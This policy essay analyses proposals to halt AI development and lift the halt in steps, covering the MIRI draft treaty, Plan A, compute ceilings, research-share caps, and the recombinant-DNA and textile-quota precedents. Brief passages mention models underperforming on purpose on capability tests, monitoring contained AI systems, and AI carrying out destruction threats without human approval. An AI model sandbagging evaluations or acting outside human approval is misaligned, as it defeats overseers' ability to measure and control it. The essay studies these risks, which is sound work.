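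A ban on research would probably slow this process without stopping it. If a year's worth of progress took three years, the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink to a single H100 after about seven and a half years, instead of two and a half. Even without a ban, methods for small runs may improve less than threefold a year. At the rate of 1.6 times a year that Gundlach estimated for models of a fixed size, the shrinkage would take about six years.

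The draft allows officials to change the limits, and its technical body would test how capable models trained within them had become. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The two rival governments would therefore have to keep agreeing on tighter rules, each placing a greater burden on their own citizens than the last. If they failed to agree, the limit would stay the same and developers could train more capable models under it every year.

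### How the draft would end

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a cautious international project was ready to continue development. Companies would find these conditions harder to plan around than a fixed date.

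Under the MIRI draft, a country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to spend that time giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Japan, by contrast, gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties and used the time to design battleships. If a country that left the MIRI agreement then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still impose sanctions on it or, as a last resort, use force.

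A small country might obey this rule because the United States and China could together enforce it. Neither of those two seems likely to accept it if it were leaving the agreement itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that worried governments could require new chips to have locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing their approval, so a country that left would lose the use of its chips.

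### What the draft would cost

People could keep using existing AI models, but owners would have to switch off their chips if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing. New models above the limit would need a special exemption, even for harmless purposes such as driving cars. Scher and colleagues allowed wide use of existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. AI now speeds up its own development, so an agreement signed today might have to control what people ask existing models to do, which would be harder to check and more intrusive.

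Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The United States has restricted research before, on nuclear weapons and, until 1996, on some kinds of cryptography, but far fewer companies and universities worked on nuclear weapons than now work on machine learning. A government could also misuse interviews with researchers and monitoring of their jobs. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more likely to concentrate power, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This comparison is fair for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see only the new surveillance.

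The rules would also affect ordinary computing, because countries outside the agreement would need permission to buy any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Many of these countries would probably join to avoid that, which is the draft's aim.

The provision for force carries a different risk. It would let a country attack a data centre if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project and milder measures had failed or would take too long. But an international inspection of a suspicious site would need every council member's consent, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites. A government that suspected the other might have to choose between trusting it and acting on secret intelligence that could be wrong.

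### The objection that a shutdown would not last

The AI Futures Project objects to a shutdown mainly because it thinks the deal would probably break down eventually. One Plan A author estimates a 35% to 40% chance that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. Plan A would let capability rise slowly under supervision. The author suspects it would last longer than a shutdown because better AI systems could help countries develop technology that makes the deal more stable, but admits that AI progress could also make it less stable.

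The argument is mostly about how countries use the time. If a deal collapsed after three years, countries following Plan A would have spent those years getting help from improving AI systems, for instance with alignment research, while countries that had shut down development would have had much weaker help. The author still thinks a shutdown that failed this way would leave the world better off than a race from the start, and prefers a shutdown to every plan the group considered except Plan A.

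Whether developers restart from a worse position depends mainly on what built up during the halt. If the halt in the MIRI draft lasts ten years, the stock of chips doubles, and methods improve at a third of their old rate, effective compute grows about 78-fold. At the old rate of 15-fold a year, that growth would take 19 months, so even after developers used all the built-up compute and methods, they would be more than eight years behind where they would have been without the halt. If the agreement capped only large training runs, and chips and methods kept improving at their old rates, the remaining delay would be about two and a half years. Strict limits on inputs therefore weaken the durability objection considerably, but they do not address the complaint that safety researchers would spend those ten years working with old models.

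Supporters of a shutdown also think its rule is easier to keep. Governments would allow no new frontier models to be trained until there was a very strong consensus that training them was safe. Under Plan A, governments would have to judge each new level of capability, often with companies pressing them to approve it. One supporter points to human cloning as a technology that countries have long held back, though far less money depends on cloning than on AI.

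The comparison between the two plans is uneven. In a follow-up to AI 2040, Larsen noted that nobody had publicly written a scenario for a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and that plans without such a scenario are more likely to have hidden difficulties. A shutdown scenario might reveal problems that supporters of a shutdown have not noticed, or show that some of the AI Futures Project's worries are exaggerated.

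### Leaving little to race with

Some readers of Plan A answered the durability objection with a more drastic proposal that governments destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the halt then broke down, countries would have little to race with. Scher and colleagues think it might take a country a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They did not propose such destruction themselves, because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough to let people keep using them.

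According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds in reverse, cutting the stock of chips to a tenth would stretch a one-year takeoff to about five years. Other governments would then have much longer to respond, and probably enough time to negotiate a new agreement.

However, a secret project would matter more if the world had fewer chips. A defender of Plan A imagined one with 100,000 chips that kept finding better methods for ten years while official talks about restarting AI made no progress. At the end of 2025, that many H100s would have been 0.5% of the world's stock. If governments had destroyed 90% of the stock, the project would have had about 5% of what remained. In Plan A, where the stock grows a hundredfold within a few years, it would have 0.005%. The defender still thought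 that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better.

Destroying factories would also do more damage outside AI than some supporters expect, because TSMC and the memory makers make chips for phones and cars too. One reader thought the effects would be limited apart from a stock-market crash. Another proposed retiring the machines that print advanced chips, and accepted that this would take computer hardware back to roughly the level of 2005. Countries would have to keep the ban long after most people had forgotten why it began, and every industry that wanted faster computers would have a reason to oppose it.

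In the Forethought essay, Davidson suggests a milder version, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through better methods. If this turned out to be a mistake, they could build more chips later, whereas people would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and relying on them may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to follow. Davidson leans towards starting this way but is not sure it is safer. This approach would also bring back the problem of the fixed limit, because better methods would make a small hidden cluster more useful every year.

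### Making the build-up reversible

Plan A instead lets chips accumulate and relies on mutually assured compute destruction to remove them if the deal fails. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its home territory. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them permission to run. People could use far more AI than under a shutdown. If the deal broke down, both countries would in theory be left with roughly the hardware they had before it.

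A government would have to be able to carry out this threat very quickly. The AI Futures Project estimates that a takeoff that would have lasted a year before the deal would last about two weeks with 2033 chips and less than a day with 2040 chips. Within that time, the government would have to detect a violation, decide how to respond and disable the chips. Davidson doubts that inspectors could be both fast and reliable enough, especially if the other side used its own AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

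Davidson doubts even more that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation, since it would lose its own data centres if it responded. The responding country would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the lost chips. By the late 2030s in the scenario, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

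Carrying out the threat would leave China further behind the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each also keeps a reserve that the threat does not cover, about as large as its compute before the deal. If they destroyed everything else, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. China would then have a strong reason not to carry out its threat, and the United States could even gain an advantage by starting the destruction itself. Neither country could take back the published methods, so a new race would still begin with better algorithms than the old one.

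Davidson's possible solution is to have highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy before anyone could check it. The scenario gives little evidence about how real governments would handle such a system. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a story in which America "makes only good choices".

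Each side would also be tempted to break the deal first. If a secret project could produce superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected its rival might start its own project before it had proof. If chips stayed near their pre-deal level and methods improved little, the takeoff in Davidson's example would still last about a year, so a suspicious government could try diplomacy and sanctions before considering a race or force.

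## Lifting the halt in steps

The overhang argument assumes that a halt ends abruptly. Even if governments can't stop chips and methods from building up, they can control how fast developers use them by lifting restrictions gradually. Writing for AI Impacts in 2023, Stein-Perlman advised anyone designing a ceiling on training compute to plan for what follows it, ideally safety audits of large training runs or a ceiling that rises gradually. Leicht, who called halting and then resuming a blunder, views "pacing" more favorably, which means choosing how fast AI develops and speeding up only when security and institutions can cope.

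### Three designs

The simplest design is a ceiling on training compute that rises on a published timetable. Officials only have to count FLOP, and companies know years ahead how large a training run they may carry out. But the ceiling rises on schedule whether or not anyone has learned to make the next models safe. Better methods also get more capability from the same number of FLOP, so capability rises faster than the ceiling.

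A ceiling on capability closes that gap. Developers may use any amount of compute and any method as long as their models don't exceed a set capability level, and the authorities raise that level only after models pass safety tests. This requires a reliable measure of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many benchmarks, some of them private so that companies can't train for them. A company might instead teach its models to underperform on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could often detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing how much it improves.

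Governments could also limit each company to using a set share of its compute for capability research. A company could then still train a model of any size, but training would take longer.

| Design | When the limit rises | What developers hold in reserve if it suddenly disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling on a timetable | On published dates | Chips for much larger runs |
| Capability ceiling | After models pass safety tests | Chips, and any methods that would take them past the ceiling |
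| Cap on the share of compute for capability research | Automatically as companies buy chips, or when the authorities raise the share | Chips that serve customers or do safety research |

### How fast a compute ceiling has to rise

Suppose a two-year halt fixes the size of the largest training run at 1, while the compute available for such a run grows fourfold a year, as in Gan's model. When the halt ends, developers could carry out a run 16 times as large as the ceiling. The authorities want the ceiling to meet the old trend after another *R* years, but the trend keeps rising in the meantime. The ceiling therefore has to grow each year by a factor of

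4^((2 + *R*)/*R*)

For a return to trend in two years, the ceiling rises by a factor of 4², or 16, each year. It goes from 1 to 256, the level that four years of fourfold annual growth would have reached.

| Time taken to return to the trend | Growth of the ceiling per year | Time for the ceiling to double | Speed compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64-fold | 2 months | 3 times |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 3 months | 2 times |
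| 4 years | 8-fold | 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 8 years | 5.7-fold | 4.8 months | 1.25 times |
| Never | 4-fold | 6 months | Normal |

The speeds in the last column are values of *k* from the opening section. If developers closed the whole gap within three months of an abrupt end to the halt, they would advance at nine times the normal speed. Under the square rule, where hazard rises with the square of speed, each new level of capability would then carry nine times the usual step hazard, compared with one and a half times under the four-year schedule. Most of the benefit comes from preventing the very fast catch-up, and stretching a four-year return to eight years adds little.

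If the ceiling never rises more than fourfold a year, the 16-fold gap never closes. A government that wants progress to be no faster after the halt than before would therefore have to keep the ceiling permanently. If it wants slower progress, the gap grows even while the ceiling rises. For example, if the ceiling doubles each year, the gap would be 64-fold two years after the halt.

The gap could close if the supply of compute grew more slowly. If supply grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's stock of chips, a ceiling that rises fourfold a year would catch up in about six years. Growth has to slow eventually, since AI can't take a larger share of the world's chips and money forever. But a published timetable of higher limits gives companies a reason to keep buying chips, which a halt with no clear end might not.

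Each step should also multiply the ceiling by the same factor. Going from 1 to 256 in eight doublings gives researchers the same relative increase every three months. If a legislature instead used eight equal additions, the first would raise the ceiling 33-fold and the last by only 14%, so the schedule would include almost exactly the jump it was meant to prevent.

### Retracing the old path with less compute

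In Gan's model, the slow restart is useful in itself. Because compute keeps growing, a developer that starts late needs a smaller share of it to do the same research. If it used a share *x* originally and starts *τ* years late, it can follow its original path exactly with a share of

*x*/4^*τ*

A developer that would have used half of its compute for AI development can use one eighth after a one-year delay, or 1/32 after two years, and takeoff will take as long as it would have without the delay. The rest of its compute is available for safety research or customers.

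Gan uses this to test whether a regulator could keep the risk of catastrophe from ever exceeding about 4.9% a month without delaying any level of capability by more than a year, a limit meant to stop a rival from overtaking. Without any progress on safety, the hazard from the most capable model in the scenario would be 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's assumed rate, or about 17 months in total. The two limits allow 30 months, but developers also need time to build the models.

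Under the policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then uses one eighth to retrace the old path and the rest for safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no policy can keep them. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the scenario without a halt.

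The policy leaves customers with no compute for two and a half years, which no company could survive without outside money. Gan puts the loss at only 13% of the value of five years of service because customers later receive better models. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss would need only seven and a half months of learning, and the loss would be 4.1%.

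The model assumes that the developer obeys the rule. During the replay, the developer has four times as much compute available for research as it did at the same stage of the original path. If the rule lapsed, it could immediately return to using half its compute for research, which would double the speed of research in Gan's equation.

### Capping the share spent on capability research

One eighth is close to the cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026, although theirs would not follow a halt. From January 2027, each company could use at most 15% of its compute for capability research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or a shutdown like the one in the MIRI draft.

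The cap works only if outsiders can see how companies use their chips. Each company would log every job with its owner, chips, model and data, and sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of randomly chosen projects that it says are not capability research. An outside auditor would check these reports. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might be using 21%.

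One advantage of a share cap over a fixed ceiling is that the research allowance grows with the company's total compute, so a longer halt does not cause a larger jump when the cap is lifted. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute, including the part of customer service whose output feeds back into training. Lifting a 15% cap would let the company multiply its research compute by about 4.4, whether the cap had lasted one year or ten. Under a fixed ceiling, the increase would be 16-fold after two years and 256-fold after four. To remove a share cap over four years, the authorities would have to let research compute grow 5.8-fold a year, compared with eightfold after a two-year halt under a fixed ceiling.

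However, the AI Futures Project pointed out in August that a constant share adds most of the extra time at low capability levels. Time is more valuable late in takeoff, it argued, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help more with alignment. Under Gan's equation, cutting the share from 64% to 15% from the first day of takeoff would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 27. More than eight of the nine extra months would fall in the lower half of the capability range. Developers would cross the upper half in 3.6 months instead of 2.9.

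By this reasoning, the authorities should tighten the cap as capability rises rather than relax it in steps. They could also add a delay before companies may use a new model for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a cap slows progress immediately, while a delay helps more in the long run, and they would ideally combine the two. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day delay Amodei proposed would push back full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A delay is also easy to remove gradually, since the authorities can shorten it by a week at a time.

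*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to free compute for safety research, taking it from capability research and taking it from customers. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Under the paper's main limit on how much service customers may lose, moving their compute to safety research, most of it early, reduces the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. A government with a tight limit on lost service might therefore gain little by capping capability research. But the comparison measures each policy's burden in lost service, and the case for slower progress also rests on factors outside the model, such as the time legislatures need.

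### Raising the ceiling only when models pass tests

Tests could in principle slow the restart at the points where it is dangerous. The AI Futures Project suggested capping each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, at a threshold such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group noted that this is lax by the standards of other industries. The American aviation regulator, for example, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But a company under such a threshold can go faster by becoming safer, for instance by using a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can read.

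Developers with 16 times the compute they need would probably reach each new level soon after the authorities allowed it. The time between levels would then depend on the tests, since stored-up chips would shorten only the training. A capability ceiling appeals to people worried about an overhang mainly because chips could still accumulate without determining how fast capabilities advance.

The weakness of tying each step to a safety test is that nobody knows how to write the test. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a rule requiring a company to stop development unless it can convince auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody can yet make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements,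 under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on much as before with official approval.

Westover also thinks such a rule would stop developers too late. Stopping deployment would not address the theft of methods from a company with poor security. The AI Futures Project published both this essay and the August proposal. The proposal called a well-run system of risk thresholds ideal but warned that it would take longer to prepare and be easy to run badly. The two positions are compatible if governments begin with a cap on compute, which auditors can count, and move to tests when assessors know what to look for.

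### Plan A as a ceiling that rises, stops and rises again

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a capability ceiling. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should happen "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than in one year. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The two countries begin raising the ceiling in the early 2030s. According to Astral Codex Ten, they raise it at the same time and rate, and companies make the resulting systems available worldwide.

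In the scenario, AI development stops for a second time in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. The safety argument at that level relies on keeping the systems in data centres they can't escape, with people and other AI systems watching them, rather than on the systems being well aligned. Very large numbers of these systems then work on alignment for several years. This addresses the complaint that researchers spend a halt studying models too weak to teach them much, because the models available during the second stop are close to the dangerous ones. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they hand over some powers of government to them, such as control of nuclear weapons, and progress towards superintelligence resumes.

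*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the steps matter more than the years they take. Besides using better systems to help with alignment research, countries could agree to ban efficient but dangerous methods and use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. The author, who helped write the plan, puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% if they impose a uniform ten-year slowdown through harsh limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much the plan's supporters expect from well-chosen steps.

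Moving too slowly under Plan A also carries risks. Astral Codex Ten considers the collapse of the deal the largest, noting that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026 after Russia and the United States had kept such limits in force for decades. A country might also hide 1.5% of its chips and use them to reach superintelligence in somewhat more than ten years. Eventually, a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous system.

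These limits would be awkward if alignment took longer than planned. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarize an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the plan's authors. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, and Kokotajlo doubts that people will solve it in time. An indefinite pause would expose governments to the risks of delay that the plan was designed to limit.

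The restart in 2040 is also much less gradual than the rise before 2035. In the figures Davidson quotes in the Forethought essay, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year after that. At the slower rates, a five-year pause would end with between 3 and 32 times as much compute, or about 10 times in the middle of the range. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, a tenfold increase would make takeoff about five times as fast. In Plan A, whether the last step stays slow depends on the judgement of the aligned systems then in charge, which could choose to wait. Astral Codex Ten suggests they should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure.

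### Who decides when to move

Raising a ceiling in steps requires a new decision at every step, whereas a fixed ban requires only one. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds no procedure for these decisions in Plan A. It discusses an episode from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think the method is safe enough, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, threaten each other and eventually settle on a ban. In general, countries in the scenario ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

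The critique's objection is that agreements are supposed to narrow what countries bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does. Governments would be reluctant to expose their economies to a rival if they could handle disagreements only through another round of threats. The omission is also probably not an accident, according to the critique, because any rule that suited one of the two countries would tend not to suit the other.

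One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt something better. The author also argued that openness about research and the threat to destroy compute would be better than the present situation, even if countries had to decide case by case. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critique's point about whether governments would sign.

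If the ceiling stays where it is until both sides approve an increase, either side can make a temporary halt permanent, and the side that gains most from delay has little reason to approve. If the ceiling rises on schedule unless both sides object, the test results no longer determine whether it rises. One compromise is to raise it by default but let either side delay a given step once, for a fixed number of months, on published evidence. Nobody has worked out how such a rule would perform when one country is ahead.

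Whoever decides also has to stay in power long enough to finish. A two-year halt followed by a four-year return takes six years. If the 50% chance of breakdown within ten years cited earlier is spread evenly over time, an international slowdown has about a one-in-three chance of failing before the schedule is complete. Stein-Perlman's list of ways a ceiling could vanish includes a court ruling it illegal and a government becoming alarmed by a foreign breakthrough, either of which could happen at any time.

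An interrupted schedule still does some good. Halfway through any of the schedules in the table that return to the trend, the gap has shrunk from 16-fold to fourfold. If the authorities had kept the original ceiling for the same two extra years, the gap would have grown to 256-fold. As long as the ceiling rises faster than the supply of compute, a collapse during a graduated end would allow a much smaller sudden jump in compute use than a collapse after a longer halt.

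### Many small end dates and level rivals

Companies can prepare for each step just as they would for the end of a halt, but each step is a smaller prize. In the earlier example with invented numbers, up to 49 equally matched companies could afford to prepare for a single end date. If each of the 12 doublings in the four-year schedule is worth a twelfth of that prize, only four companies can afford to prepare for any one of them.

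The prize may not be split evenly among the steps. If one doubling lets AI do AI research unaided, that step may be worth nearly as much as all the others together. Companies would then prepare for it as they would for a single end date, although they might not know in advance which step it was. A data centre built early can also be used at every later step, so the company doesn't have to pay for it again.

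A more serious difficulty is that rivals catch up under the ceiling and can keep up as it rises. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage over China consists mainly of having about nine times as much AI compute, and that the United States might therefore lose little speed overall from a slowdown. Suppose the largest Chinese run is one ninth the size of the largest American one when a two-year halt begins, and compute grows fourfold a year in both countries. China reaches the ceiling after 19 months. By the end of the halt, China could do a run 1.8 times the ceiling, and the United States could do one 16 times the ceiling.

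If the ceiling then rises 16-fold a year, China can match it for about five months before it runs short of chips and falls behind. At eightfold a year, it can keep up for ten months. At fourfold, it can keep up indefinitely because its chip supply grows as fast as the ceiling. The more slowly the ceiling rises, the longer the two countries remain level, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take less care when the lead is smaller. If the limit failed during that time, the race would begin with both countries at the same capability.

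While the ceiling holds, neither country can get ahead by being careless, and both have to meet the same tests. A level position might also make it easier for the country that is behind to sign an agreement. Plan A is meant to create such a position, with dozens of companies around the world catching up. But the United States would still have its advantage in chips, which Parrack considers decisive, and each side would still have less time to respond as chips accumulate, as in Gan's model of an agreement.

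### Recombinant DNA after 1976

Biology offers a precedent for relaxing restrictions in steps as evidence allows. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because bacteria carrying the new genes might spread disease. The experiments resumed in 1975 under strict precautions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules that banned six kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one built for the most dangerous germs. Many of the permitted experiments also had to use weakened bacteria.

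In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* most researchers used was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also tested the risk in a sealed laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into these bacteria and giving them to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH lowered the requirements for most experiments at the start of 1979 and loosened them further over the next few years, until most work needed little more than ordinary precautions.

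No step led to a surge of accidents, but several groups raced to be first to make human insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 a San Francisco team working on the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. A Harvard group took its work to a military laboratory in England that met the strictest standard. Genentech's team built the human gene from chemicals, which put the work under lighter rules, and succeeded in August 1978. Even though the rules were adjusted as evidence came in, competitors broke one shortly before it changed and looked for methods that were less restricted.

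The NIH was well placed to manage the change because it paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money, and its advisory committee lasted for more than forty years. A result about one strain of bacteria also held for every later experiment with that strain. AI regulators could rely less on earlier results, because each step brings a more capable model to which previous tests may not apply. The NIH relaxed its rules mainly because the original fears proved exaggerated. A regulator whose tests confirmed the danger would not have that reason to relax its rules, but might face the same pressure to do so.

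### Textile quotas from 1995 to 2005

From 1974, rich countries set quotas on cloth and clothing from developing countries. An agreement that took effect with the World Trade Organization in January 1995 required them to end the quotas and bring textiles under ordinary trade rules in four steps over ten years. Each step had to cover a set share of the country's 1990 textile imports, measured by volume.

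| Date | Share of imports freed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | 16% | 16% |
| January 1998 | 17% | 33% |
| January 2002 | 18% | 51% |
| January 2005 | 49% | 100% |

Even the schedule thus left almost half to the last day. In practice it was worse, because the importing countries chose which products to free at each step. They began with goods on which they had few or no quotas and kept most of the limits that actually restricted trade until the end. The remaining quotas grew somewhat faster each year, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

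China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and built up a huge clothing industry. In the first quarter of 2005, American imports of Chinese cotton trousers and knitted cotton shirts were each more than ten times as large as a year earlier. Part of the rise came from orders that buyers had held back until the quotas ended. Total American clothing imports grew far less, because Chinese goods mostly replaced those from other countries. This is the kind of jump expected under the overhang argument, and it came after a ten-year phase-out with precise dates.

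Governments soon restored some of the limits, using a safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the World Trade Organization. The European Union agreed new quotas with China in June 2005, and by August tens of millions of garments were stuck at European ports because importers had used up the quotas. The United States reached a similar agreement in November. The European limits lasted until the end of 2007 and the American ones until the end of 2008.

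The textile agreement had the formal procedure that critics say Plan A lacks, including a body to supervise each step. It failed to smooth the change because it measured progress by total volume instead of by the limits that mattered. An AI timetable could fail in the same way if a government met its early targets by exempting medical models and driverless cars, which few developers were waiting to scale up, and left general-purpose models until the last date. Trade officials could put quotas back on trousers within months because every shipment still had to pass through customs. AI regulators could stop the next large training run just as quickly, but any models developers had already trained would still exist.
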